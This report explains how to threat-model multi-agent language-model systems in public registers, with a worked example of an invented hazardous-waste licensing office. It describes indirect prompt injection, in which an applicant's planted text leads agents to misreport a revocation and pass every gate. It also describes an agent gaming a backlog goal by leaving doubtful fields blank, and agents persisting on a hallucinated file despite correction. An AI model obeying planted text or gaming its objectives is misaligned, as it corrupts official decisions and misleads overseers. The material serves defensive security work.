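# Threat modelling for multi-agent language-model systems in governance infrastructure

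## What these systems are and what a threat model is

Governance infrastructure is the set of systems an institution uses to decide, approve, record and audit, such as a licensing office's case files, a benefits system, or a land or company register. Some institutions are beginning to use language-model programs in these systems to read incoming papers, draft decisions and prepare register entries. When several of these programs work together and some of the papers come from other organisations, an outsider who controls one document may be able to affect a decision several steps away. Threat modelling means working out in advance who might try that, where they could get in, and what the design relies on to stop them.

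### The parts of the system

The basic unit of these systems is the agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns that text into actions and feeds the outcome back as more text. A tool is any function that this software lets the model call, such as searching a database, opening a file or writing a row in a table. A model that summarises one document and stops is not an agent under this definition. The loop matters for security because something the model reads at one step can change what the program does at the next.

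Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the behaviour of one can depend on another. They may interact through messages, structured requests between programs, or a file that both open. Often an orchestrator, usually itself an agent, divides the task among the others. Each running copy counts as a separate agent, even when all the copies come from one specification, so ten agents may well share a single weakness.

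In official work the material often comes from a federation, a group of organisations that exchange data or run agents under common rules, with none in control of the whole. Material that arrives from another member, such as a police certificate, a tax status or a foreign regulator's file on a company, is a federated input. An extraction agent reads it and pulls out the relevant names, dates and findings. An assessment agent compares these with the rules and drafts a decision. The draft must then pass one or more checks, called verification gates, before it moves to the next stage. A gate may be fixed code that checks, for example, whether the expiry date is later than the issue date, a second model that checks whether the draft follows from the file, or an official who signs. At the end a recorder, the only component with permission to write, enters the result in the shared record, which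 is a register, log or memory store that other agents and organisations read and rely on. The commit is the moment the entry takes effect. If someone catches a mistake before the commit, the draft has to be redone, but after the commit another agency may already have acted on the mistake.

A trust boundary is any point where data or requests pass between parties or components that the institution trusts to different degrees. One is where the partner's document enters the system. Another is between the extraction agent, which has read outside text, and the recorder, which can write to the register. A third, easier to overlook, is the register itself, because an agent that consults it later will treat whatever another agent wrote there as fact.

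*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' official summary of the Australian study, describes how agents came to accept a false claim as fact with no attacker present. In a public experiment, several agents shared a file system. One hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted. They put all their effort into recovering it, even though people repeatedly told them there had never been a list. This is a single anecdote from a setting very different from a public register, but anyone who can introduce a claim into a multi-agent system could exploit the same route from claim to file to accepted fact.

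### Instructions and data in one stream

A conventional database can keep a command separate from the values it uses. The programmer first sends the command with blanks for the values, and the database fixes the command's structure. The database then treats whatever fills the blanks as a value, even if it contains the text of another command.

A language model has no separate step for distinguishing instructions from other text. The surrounding software joins the institution's standing instructions, the current task, the partner's letter and the results of earlier tool calls into one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). The model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next, so any part can affect the result. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts more weight than others. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model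 won't treat a sentence in the letter as a command.

A filter cannot simply strip out commands, because official papers are full of them. For example, an applicant may write "please update my address", or a court order may direct the registrar to remove an entry. The agent has to respond to such sentences. Whether one is a legitimate request, a quotation or an attack depends on its meaning and context, and the component that interprets these is the same one that needs protection.

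Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker writes to the model, for instance as an applicant typing into a chat window. In the indirect form, the text is in material the model reads while working, and the attacker may never touch the system. The indirect form is a bigger problem for a federation because a partner can, in good faith, forward a document in which a third party has planted instructions. The partner's digital signature will still verify, since the partner did send the document.

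Adding agents makes it harder to tell where a text came from. The assessment agent receives the extraction agent's summary as an internal message, and unless the system is designed to pass along a label of origin, nothing in the message shows that some of its wording came from outside the institution. Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor that agents tend to assume the requests they receive have been authorised. They link this to the "confused deputy", a component that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. They also describe malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent.

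The control they return to most often is the structured handoff, in which agents pass fixed fields, such as a claim number, policy number, incident date and amount, instead of free text. This leaves much less room for hostile instructions, because a date field cannot hold one. But official files also need reasons and remarks, which are free text. A strict format offers little protection against false information, since a false date can still be in the correct format.

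### Threat models and red teams

A threat model is a written account of what needs protection, who might attack it and with what access, where their data or requests enter, how harm could follow, and what must be true for the defences to hold. For a public register, the things to protect include the correctness of each entry, the confidentiality of the files, and the office's ability to keep deciding cases and to explain a decision a year later. Attackers differ mainly in access. An applicant can write one document, while a member of the federation can send thousands of well-formed records. Somebody who has taken over a member's account looks exactly like that member.

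Threat modelling differs from ordinary risk assessment because it considers deliberate attacks. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) covers only agents inside one organisation and excludes adversarial scenarios. The failures it analyses come mostly from unreliable models, such as an error that passes from one agent to the next, or agents with similar models that all go wrong on the same input. An average error rate is informative for failures of this kind. If a gate misses one faulty draft in a thousand, that is the share of random mistakes that will get through. But an attacker who can resubmit drafts, or test them on a copy of the same model, will search for one that passes, and the average is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

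The main warning in that earlier study, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", applies with or without an attacker. A threat model therefore has to cover the links between agents and their shared record as well as each agent.

A red team attacks a system, with the owner's permission, to test its defences. Reid and colleagues' 2026 study gives red-teamers two roles. In adversarial testing, they act as a counterparty and attack the agent from outside. In containment testing, they stand in for the agent's own model and try to break out of the guardrails and tool limits around it. Containment testing in effect assumes that the attacker already controls the model's output. An institution that runs only adversarial tests learns how hard it is to subvert an agent, but little about what a subverted agent could do to the register.

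### Who can act on a risk

Finding a weakness is of limited use if nobody has the power to fix it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect, change or stop any of them, so it can apply every control itself. This still holds when the organisation buys from a vendor, because Reid and colleagues treat the two as joint deployers of one agent.

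Under federated governance, each organisation governs its own agents, and a common framework governs interactions between organisations. The members may agree on the framework themselves, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set it. It consists of an agreement (obligations, liability, disputes) and infrastructure (message formats, identity systems, shared logs). No member can look inside another's agents or reverse what another has done. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 in an online marketplace. The agent negotiates for several days, and the company lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it closes a deal for more than the new limit. The company could have prevented this by making the agent seek confirmation before committing, and the marketplace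 could have provided a cooling-off period. After the deal, the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A public body faces much the same problem when it withdraws a permission but a partner's agent still relies on an out-of-date copy.

Open environments have no common authority. A deploying organisation can limit what its agents can do and treat every counterparty as potentially hostile. Alternatively, it can adopt voluntary standards and deal only with agents that meet them, though the identity registries and reputation systems this requires are largely immature. Some risks at this tier have no owner. No party has the standing to issue and revoke agent identities across an open population, and no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure.

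Reid and colleagues use "organisation" for any unit of governing authority, down to a division or a team, so two ministries of the same government can form a federation. They also hold that an organisation enters a tier by its own deployment decisions, but this conflicts with their caution that a service designed for human customers acquires an outside agent as soon as a customer uses one. An agency's application portal can therefore enter the open tier without the agency deciding that it should. It seems safer to assign a tier to each link than to the system as a whole. For example, the internal pipeline may be singular, the exchange with partner bodies federated, and the public portal open.

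### What governments run and what they have announced

On the available evidence, few systems fit the whole description. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design. In systems with several stages, a router typically passed a query and its full context to a specialist agent, and often only one agent was active at a time. Coding tools were an exception because their main agent starts worker agents for sub-tasks. Office assistants were another because assistants serving different people can interact through shared documents and calendars. Nobody designs this second kind of multi-agent system, so an inventory could easily miss it. The findings come from consultations with selected firms, including marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, and Reid and colleagues thank ten people for these consultations. They provide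 a reasonable snapshot of industry but are not a survey of government.

Estonia has gone furthest towards a network of government assistants. Its Bürokratt service was running in 22 public-sector service environments as of March 2026, according to the OECD's *Burokratt* (2025). The service helps people find information about public services and directs them to a member of staff when it can't help further, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Artificial Intelligence*. These are modest functions, and neither involves writing to a register.

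Apolitical, a platform for public servants, describes a roadmap for a more ambitious version of Bürokratt. A central classifier would first let the separate assistants pass queries to one another. Later, each institution would run its own agent in a cooperating network, and the agents could file an application or make a booking. GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* placed the start of work on personalised agents in 2026. Such a network would be a federation in the sense used here, and the classifier would be an obvious target because it would determine which agency's agent sees which request.

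Estonia is also working on the rules such a network would need. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a one-million-euro project, running from May 2026 to April 2028, on how a public service can verify whom an agent represents and what it may do. The project separates permission to read information, permission to act, and a person's approval or signature, so permission to read should not imply permission to act. It builds on X-tee, the layer through which Estonian organisations already exchange data. Its pilot, on one selected service process, has not started yet.

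The Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* announced digital identities for agents, with powers that an owner could restrict, for example to viewing data or making payments under a ceiling. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports that the bill, since narrowed, would at first let private individuals register one agent each and would exclude companies. Cybernetica, a firm that helped build the country's e-government systems, called the draft dangerous in its current form, partly because registering an agent achieves nothing without a strong way to authenticate it. Only the Government Office approved the draft by the deadline, and no ministry did.

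Elsewhere, the systems are separate tools and early previews. The United Arab Emirates launched agents for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support in May 2026, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The newspaper describes each agent as supporting its own function, with the customer-service agent supplying information to human staff. The country's target is to provide half of all government services through agentic AI within two years.

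In the United States, MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) covers a product that, as described, comes closer to the architecture above. Google says it processes pay stubs and leases submitted by the public, compares bids with procurement rules, and connects to agency systems and other vendors' agents. The product went into preview on 20 October 2026, with the federal health department and the state of Missouri among its first users. Google also advertises that staff can describe what they want and the model will select the tools and workflows. This deserves a red team's attention because, if the same model also reads the submitted documents, text from outside the trust boundary could influence which tools it selects.

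PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that more than half of US federal agencies plan to pilot AI agents, but fewer than a third have an oversight framework and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching an agent off.

Public-sector oversight may also be poorly timed for these systems. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies. Compliance units at these agencies could veto a project, but they became involved at particular events, such as a new project, a new kind of data or a new stage of deployment, and oversight generally did not continue after approval. The sample is small, comes from one country and was drawn from a course that one of the researchers coordinated. If the pattern is common, though, a threat model written for approval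 will describe the partners, models and data feeds in place at the time. If a partner later replaces its extraction model, the inputs will change without triggering a review at the agency that receives them.

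## How a red team builds the threat model, with a worked example

Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams with threat modelling, breaks the process into four questions (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, *Threat modeling*, 2020): what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? For a multi-agent system in a public office, a red team can answer them in nine steps. The team decides the scope and which harms matter, draws the data flows, marks each trust boundary, lists who can write to each input, profiles the attackers, writes down the design's assumptions, traces attack paths, ranks them, and turns each one into a test. In practice the team often returns to earlier steps, because tracing a path often reveals a writer or an assumption nobody had listed.

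The example is an invented office that licenses firms to haul hazardous waste. Before granting or renewing a licence, the office needs to know whether the firm owes tax, who owns it, and whether the neighbouring jurisdiction has revoked its licence there. A tax office, a company register and the neighbouring jurisdiction send these records. An intake agent extracts the relevant fields from them and from the applicant's own papers. An assessment agent compares the fields with the rules and drafts a decision.

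The design has three gates. Gate 1 is fixed code that checks the format of each incoming record and the partner's digital signature. Gate 2 is a second language model that reviews the draft. Gate 3 is an official who approves or rejects it. A recorder then writes the approved decision to a shared register. The three partners read this register. The office's own agents also read it when a firm applies for renewal, so the system's decisions become part of its input the following year.

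### Scope and harms

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends starting with what the system is for, what data it holds, and what would happen in the real world if its confidentiality, integrity or availability failed. It helps to write the answers as events the office's staff would recognise. For the waste office, the worst event is probably a valid entry for a firm that should not be on the road. The opposite mistake, a refusal or revocation for an honest firm, puts people out of work. A firm's tax details could also reach a competitor, and a backlog could keep sound firms off the road for months.

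The scope is harder to settle in a federation. Microsoft advises teams to limit it mainly to what they develop or directly interface with. The UK Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling* also has teams consider how other services, if compromised, could threaten theirs, and how theirs could threaten others. The wider scope suits the waste office because its partners act on its entries. The red team has no permission to attack the tax office's systems, but it can treat the tax office as a black box that may send anything its key can sign. It can also ask what each partner does with a register entry after reading it.

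Both guides suggest dividing a large system into parts and modelling them in separate sessions. That keeps the meetings manageable, but an attack that passes through four components may fall outside every session. The waste office would need at least one more session in which the whole team follows one application from the applicant's first form to the renewal a year later.

### Data flows, boundaries and writers

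A data flow diagram shows which components exchange data and in which direction. The main line for the waste office is:

partner's record → gate 1 → intake agent → assessment agent → gate 2 → gate 3 → recorder → shared register

Two more arrows complete the diagram. One runs from the applicant's papers through gate 1, which can check only their format because they carry no partner's signature. The other runs from the register back to the partners and the office's agents. A team that draws the system as a pipeline can easily leave out this return arrow and so miss every attack that depends on a false entry later being used as evidence.

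Next, the team marks the trust boundaries. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew eight in a model of a healthcare system. They treated flows that cross a boundary as possible attack paths and assumed that flows inside one were secure. This saves a lot of work, but a misplaced boundary can hide an attack path. If the waste office put both agents inside one boundary, nobody would examine the summary that the intake agent sends to the assessment agent, even though the intake agent has just read a stranger's letter. It seems safer to draw a boundary wherever a component that has read outside text passes something to another component, and wherever the receiver has more power than the sender.

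For each input, the team then lists everyone whose words can end up in it. This list is often longer than the list of senders. In the invented federation, the tax office's record contains a status code and a date, so an applicant can affect it only by paying or not paying tax. The company register's record includes the firm's own description of its business. The neighbouring authority's record has a remarks field, and its clerks sometimes paste in the firm's account of a past offence. An applicant can therefore put text into two of the three partners' records, and both arrive with a valid signature. Only the recorder can write to the shared register, but the assessment agent's words also reach it, because the recorder copies in the note on licence conditions that the agent drafts.

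### Five sources of harm

In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and argue that a threat model must state the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, and the party and property that need protection. They distinguish between attackers who control outside content, those who use the system as authorised users, those who control a participating agent, and those who control shared infrastructure such as the message router. Position alone doesn't determine what an attacker can do. For example, one person with an account at a partner may be able to change only one record, while another at the same partner may be able to change all of them.

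The outside applicant at the waste office has the least access. They want a licence, or perhaps want a rival to lose one. They control their own papers and any text of theirs that a partner forwards, and they can reapply after a refusal. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, model the same kind of attacker in a six-agent financial pipeline, where the attacker controls no agent but does control content that at least one agent processes.

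A compromised partner is one where an attacker has taken over an account or a signing key, for example at the tax office. The attacker can send false records in bulk, correctly formatted and validly signed, until the tax office notices and cancels the key. The tax office is also a victim, so it has good reason to help with the investigation.

A dishonest partner can send the same records, but nobody will cancel the key. The neighbouring authority might play down a revocation to keep a local employer in business. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that agents under separate owners may withhold or distort information in their owners' interest, a risk that designers of single-organisation systems rarely plan for. Their position paper has no experiments, but the point would hold even without agents.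 The waste office can't rely on this partner's logs or on its help in undoing the damage.

An insider may be an official, an administrator or a supplier's engineer. Some can approve a bad case outright. Others can edit the agents' standing instructions, change a case while it waits for the recorder, or delete log entries. Their access is legitimate, so authentication does not stop them.

The last source of harm is an agent that does damage although nobody directing it intends harm. It might merge the records of two firms with similar names, or invent a tax clearance. The US government's request for information on agent security, in the Federal Register (2026), lists the behaviour of uncompromised models as a risk separate from attacks and backdoors. One of its examples is specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as written but defeats the purpose. If the waste office told its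 assessment agent to clear the backlog, the agent might leave doubtful fields blank because gate 2 returns fewer drafts that way, and a filter for hostile text would not detect the problem.

### The assumption register

Every design depends on assumptions. Microsoft's examples include the assumption that all authenticated users have benign intent, which a dishonest partner would violate. *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024), a web page on a study of assumptions made by students and experts, describes making assumptions as integral to secure design but often neglected. An assumption register lists and numbers the assumptions, with a test for each. The waste office depends on seven assumptions.

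1. A validly signed claim is true. Gate 1 can establish that the tax office's key signed a record. It cannot establish that the tax office is right, or that the tax office wrote every word.

2. Agents treat received documents as data. A sentence in the neighbour's remarks field should count as something the neighbour reported, whatever its grammar, and never as an instruction to the agent.

3. Gates fail independently. Gate 2 adds little if it runs the same model as the assessment agent or reads only that agent's summary. Yang and colleagues warn that a shared model, prompt or poisoned source can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

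4. The recorder writes exactly what the official approved. Suppose the official approves a draft at noon and the recorder fetches the current version of the case at one o'clock. Any change made in that hour has passed no gate.

5. Existing records are safe to read. The agents treat last year's entry as settled fact, although last year's agents drafted it.

6. The logs let staff trace a bad write and undo it. Ko and colleagues doubt this for systems that cross organisational lines. Each organisation keeps its own logs, and a model blends its inputs in a way that strips off any label of origin. Correcting the office's own register also leaves the partners' copies wrong.

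7. The official sees evidence that does not come only from the agents. If the screen shows a summary by the intake agent, a draft by the assessment agent and a tick from gate 2, the official is checking the models' work against the models' work.

The attacker profiles depend on different assumptions in this list failing. A dishonest partner needs only the first assumption to fail, and can succeed while every agent works as designed. An applicant who plants text relies on agents failing to treat it as data, and usually on weak gates too. An insider will look for weaknesses in the interval between approval and commit, and then in the logs. An agent that invents a clearance does lasting harm if the official never sees the original record and later agents read the resulting entry as fact.

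### STRIDE, and what a review of single components misses

STRIDE is Microsoft's long-established checklist of threats, named after the initials of its six categories. The Government Security Group recommends STRIDE among other methods, and DSIT's *Conducting a STRIDE-based threat analysis* (2024) gives local authorities a version for "connected places" technology. A chart by Shostack pairs each category with the security property it violates. The waste office examples are invented.

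| Category | Property it violates | Example at the waste office |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone sends a record while posing as the tax office |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the expiry date of a licence in the register |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An official denies having approved a licence, and the logs cannot settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A published decision quotes the firm's tax debts |
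| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of valid records leaves officials no time for real cases |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An applicant's text leads an agent to use a permission the applicant lacks |

Teams commonly apply the list in one of two ways. In STRIDE-per-element, the team takes one component at a time and asks which categories apply. In STRIDE-per-interaction, it does the same for each exchange, consisting of a sender, a receiver and what passes between them. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) explains that the second method is used because threats arise from interactions and analysts can't always discuss them component by component. The method still examines only one exchange at a time, and the experimental evidence for it is weak, even though it may seem the obvious choice for agents. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams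 and large language models* (2024) recounts a controlled experiment in which the per-interaction teams did better, but without a significant difference in productivity or precision.

Suppose a reviewer checks each component of the waste office separately, and every one passes. Partners authenticate themselves, and gate 1 verifies their signatures. The intake agent can read files but not change them. The assessment agent has no access to the register, and gate 2 has no tools. The official logs in with two-factor authentication, and the recorder accepts only cases that an official has approved.

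One applicant is a haulier whose licence the neighbouring authority has revoked. The haulier sends that authority a written explanation containing text meant for a language model. A clerk pastes the explanation into the remarks field, and the authority signs the record. The record passes Gate 1 because its format and signature are in order. The intake agent follows the planted text and summarises the revocation as resolved. The assessment agent receives this summary as an ordinary internal message and drafts a grant. Gate 2 compares the draft with the summary, and the two agree. The official sees a clean summary and a positive review, and approves the application. The recorder then writes the entry. The neighbouring authority reads the entry, takes it as a sign that the waste office trusts the firm, and reinstates the firm. At renewal, the waste office receives the neighbour's new record,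 which looks like independent support for the original mistake.

The haulier used nobody else's identity, broke no signature and edited no stored file, and every component stayed within its permissions. The planted text could still count as an elevation of privilege, since it gave the haulier influence over a decision that belongs to the office, and a careful reviewer might catch it at the intake agent. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes a similar case in which an office assistant reads e-mail. The assistant looks compliant when each component is reviewed separately, but applying STRIDE to the whole attack path exposes the problem. The STRIDE categories are therefore still useful if the team applies them to a sequence of steps.

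*ASTRIDE* (2025) proposes extending the checklist with threats specific to AI, such as prompt injection and context poisoning. Catalogues written for agents, such as OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), add more threats of this kind. The extra categories help the team name each step of an attack more precisely, but the team still has to work out how the steps connect.

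Published examples show both ways of working. The UK Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model* covers a fictional grants service, marking 14 threat events on a diagram and giving each a STRIDE label. In one event a malicious user changes the bank account that receives a grant, and in another a malicious user clears the logs. An attacker would probably do both, but the document lists them in separate rows with separate mitigations. The service has no agents and the example is meant only to show typical output, but an office that copied the format would have no row for the haulier's attack.

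By contrast, the *Worked Example* from MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework for agent systems, traces whole attack chains. In its hypothetical software pipeline, text hidden in a proposed code change makes a reviewing agent approve the change, and a second agent prepares the infrastructure. A person sees "approved" and "healthy" on a screen and signs off, and a third agent then deploys the code using its own legitimate credentials. The harmful code now has a complete and apparently proper approval trail.

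Yang and colleagues find the same structure in a published attack on real agent software, in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send e-mail. Each step can look valid on its own, and reviewers can see the violation clearly only by tracing origin and authority from end to end. These cases show that component reviews can miss such attacks. Measuring how often they do in practice would require comparing review methods on agent systems.

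### Attack paths and attack trees

A team can't follow every possible sequence by hand, so it needs a way to organise them. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a method that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in the 1990s. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches, then estimates a cost for each step at the ends of the branches and works upwards. At an OR node, the attacker needs to complete only one branch, so the node costs as much as its cheapest branch. At an AND node, the attacker must complete every branch, so the node costs the sum of its branches.

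Here is a small tree for the waste office, with invented estimates of the attacker's work in days. The attacker wants to get an unfit firm a valid register entry, and there are three alternative ways to do it.

- Planted text: get text into a partner's record (2 days) AND make the agents draft a grant (10) AND pass gate 2 (0) AND get the official's approval (0). Total: 12 days.
- Stolen partner account: take over the account (40) AND send a false record that passes all three gates (0). Total: 40 days.
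- Insider: recruit someone who can alter a case between approval and commit. Total: 60 days.

The easiest attack takes min(12, 40, 60) = 12 days. Neither Gate 2 nor the official adds to that time, because in this design Gate 2 runs the same model as the assessment agent and reads the same summary, and the official's screen shows only what the agents produced.

The office now considers two changes. Giving gate 2 a different model and the partner's original record might add 10 days to the planted-text route, and showing the official the neighbour's revocation notice beside the draft might add another 30. With both changes that route would take 52 days, but the attacker would switch to the stolen account, which would take only 40. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person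 enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker turns to threats. The team therefore has to recalculate the whole tree after each countermeasure.

Adding up the days for the steps under an AND node also assumes that each step takes the attacker separate work. If the same planted text deceives both the assessment agent and the new gate 2, the attacker doesn't need the extra 10 days. A tree can therefore make a chain of similar gates look much harder to defeat than it is, and the office would learn this only by testing whether the gates fail independently.

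The effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker, so the profiles come before the tree. A dishonest neighbouring authority needs no setup for the stolen-account route, because it already owns the account. The effort for the easiest attack falls from 40 days to about zero, and neither countermeasure helps much, since the original record is false. The office would need evidence from a source the neighbour doesn't control, such as the court that heard the revocation case.

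Most attack trees stop when the attacker reaches the goal, but for a shared register the team should extend the tree past the commit. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks that begin with a prompt into seven steps, including persistence, which means keeping a foothold, and lateral movement, which means spreading to other systems or users. The paper offers the steps as an aid to thinking, not a fixed scheme. In the haulier example, persistence and lateral movement correspond to the two events after the entry goes live. The register preserves the false claim, and the neighbour's reinstatement spreads it.

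### Ranking the paths

Even a modest system produces more attack paths than a team can test. Nagaraja and Bahsi score each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. They judge likelihood by how much the attacker must know about the organisation's procedures and how technically difficult the attack is. Where several paths lead to the same outcome, the easiest one determines the score. They also list each threat's preconditions, which shows where threats share a cause. In their healthcare example, prompt injection and knowledge-base poisoning both depend on unchecked material from third parties, so one fix can weaken both.

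The waste office might score the planted-text route 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, giving 16. An agent that merges two firms with similar names might get 4 × 3 = 12. The stolen partner account, which is harder to obtain but could corrupt thousands of records, might get 2 × 5 = 10. These scores and their products are judgements rather than measurements. A rare disaster (1 × 5) gets the same score as a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1), although few registrars would treat them alike. A sensible tie-breaker is how hard the damage would be to reverse.

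The likelihood scale needs adapting too. Nagaraja and Bahsi's lowest level, "rare", covers attacks that require insider access. If forty people at the waste office and its supplier can edit a waiting case, rating insider attacks as "rare" would badly understate the risk.

Success rates from published experiments can't replace such judgements. Paul and Nandy report that poisoned documents worked in 48% of attempts against their six-agent system. They tested each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all 2024 models, and reported the highest of the three rates. They had also refined the attacks against the agents' own guardrails. The figure may be too high for a current model facing an unskilled applicant, or too low for a patient attacker who keeps adapting. It is a good reason to put the path on the list, but the office will need its own tests to rank it.

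### Turning paths into tests

According to Microsoft, a well-written threat names the actor, the preconditions, what the actor does and the consequences. The team turns the threat into a test by adding a result that anyone can check. For the haulier, the actor is an outside applicant whose text a partner forwards. The precondition is a free-text field that reaches the intake agent. The action is to place a harmless instruction in that field, in a copy of the system with a dummy register. The test fails if the instruction changes any extracted field, draft or entry.

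A second run helps to explain a failure. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing results with and without the interaction suspected of causing the problem. The team could give the neighbour's record directly to the assessment agent and see whether it makes the same mistake. If it does, the handoff between agents is not the main cause, and a better message format won't be enough. If it doesn't, the lost label of origin is the most likely cause.

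The table gives one test for each boundary at the waste office. The last column gives the number of the assumption it challenges.

| Boundary | What the attacker gains | Test | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant to intake agent | Influence over which facts the agent extracts | Submit papers with and without a harmless planted instruction, and compare the extracted fields | 2 |
| Partner to gate 1 | False facts with a valid signature | Send a correctly signed record that contradicts another source, and see whether anyone notices before the commit | 1 |
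| Intake agent to assessment agent | Outside text that passes for an internal message | Follow a marked sentence through the handoff, and check that its label of origin survives | 2 |
| Assessment agent to gate 2 | One error that passes two checks | Give both models the same faulty cases, and count how often they miss the same ones | 3 |
| Case file to official | A genuine approval for a false summary | Give officials drafts that conflict with the original records, with and without those records on screen | 7 |
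| Official to recorder | An entry that nobody approved | Change one field after approval, and check that the recorder refuses to write | 4 |
| Register to partners and agents | A false entry that later counts as evidence | Plant a marked false entry in the dummy register, run a renewal, and see whether the agent checks the original source | 5 |
| All components to the logs | Damage that staff cannot trace or reverse | Ask staff who did not plant the false entry to find its source and every copy, and to correct them by a deadline | 6 |

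The tests vary in difficulty. An engineer can check in an afternoon whether the recorder refuses an altered case, and the right answer is the same every time. The tests of the two agents and gate 2 need many repetitions because a model may respond differently to the same file. The test of officials needs enough people and cases to distinguish the effect of poor evidence on the screen from that of one official's bad day. The last test may be the hardest to arrange because finding every copy of an entry requires the partners to take part.

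A failed test should lead to a design change or to a written decision to accept the risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. The Government Security Group advises repeating the exercise whenever a design change affects security or a new threat appears, and asking people who missed the workshops to review the result. In a federation, the red team should also repeat it when a partner changes how it produces its records, because that can add a writer to a field while the format and the signature stay the same.

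## What frameworks and government guidance cover, and what they miss

A red team that works only from its own diagram will find only the attacks its members can imagine. Published frameworks add attacks that other specialists have thought of. Specialists list a threat because they have seen it in research or practice, or because they find it plausible, so its inclusion does not show how often it happens. Because these lists rest on expert judgement, how far to trust one depends partly on who wrote it and how.

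### OWASP's threat lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community whose volunteers write free security guides. Companies also take part in its work on agents, including Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI and describes itself as an official sponsor of the initiative. Vendors see many attacks, but they have a commercial reason to stress the threats their products address.

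OWASP's master list for agents has 15 threats, such as memory poisoning, tool misuse and identity spoofing. OWASP's April 2025 guide applies this list to multi-agent systems and adds scenarios, numbered up to T47. Analysts using the guide also consider four properties of agents that can make a threat worse: non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs), autonomy, the difficulty of managing agents' identities, and communication between agents.

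Non-determinism alone makes a single test unreliable at the waste office, the invented licensing body from the worked example. Suppose a planted sentence misleads the intake agent in 5% of attempts. A team that tries it once will probably see nothing wrong. But an applicant who can submit the same papers ten times has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The office should therefore limit how often an applicant can resubmit.

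OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* is a shorter, ranked list. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes the ten categories in OWASP's list. The table pairs these categories with invented examples, and its last column shows which of the waste office's assumptions each example would break.

| Category | Example at the waste office | Assumption |
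|---|---|---|
| ASI01: goal hijacking | Text in the neighbour's remarks field leads the intake agent to report a revocation as resolved | 2 |
| ASI02: tool misuse | Planted text makes the assessment agent look up a competitor's tax record | 2 |
| ASI03: identity and privilege abuse | An agent uses an official's login to send the recorder a case | 4 |
| ASI04: supply chain | The supplier of both models ships a tampered update | 3 |
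| ASI05: unexpected code execution | A file converter runs code hidden in an applicant's attachment | None |
| ASI06: memory and context poisoning | A false register entry serves as evidence at renewal | 5 |
| ASI07: insecure communication between agents | Somebody alters the intake agent's summary on its way to the assessment agent | None |
| ASI08: cascading failures | Several partners act on a false entry before anyone can trace it | 6 |
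| ASI09: exploitation of people's trust in agents | An official approves a confident summary without opening the file | 7 |
| ASI10: rogue agents | The assessment agent leaves doubtful fields blank to clear the backlog, and the official sees only its draft | 7 |

A list like this helps a team find assumptions it has not written down. The two rows without a number are assumptions that the waste office's team had not recorded. The office also depends on its file converter being safe and on messages between its agents arriving unaltered.

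The first assumption, that a validly signed claim is true, doesn't appear in the table. None of the ten headings is mainly about a partner that signs a false record with its own key. According to Nguyen and colleagues, OWASP's controls for communication between agents include digital signatures, fixed message formats and protection against replayed messages. A dishonest partner would meet all of these requirements. The controls for memory include weighting information by how much the system trusts its source, which helps only if the office already has a reason to distrust that partner.

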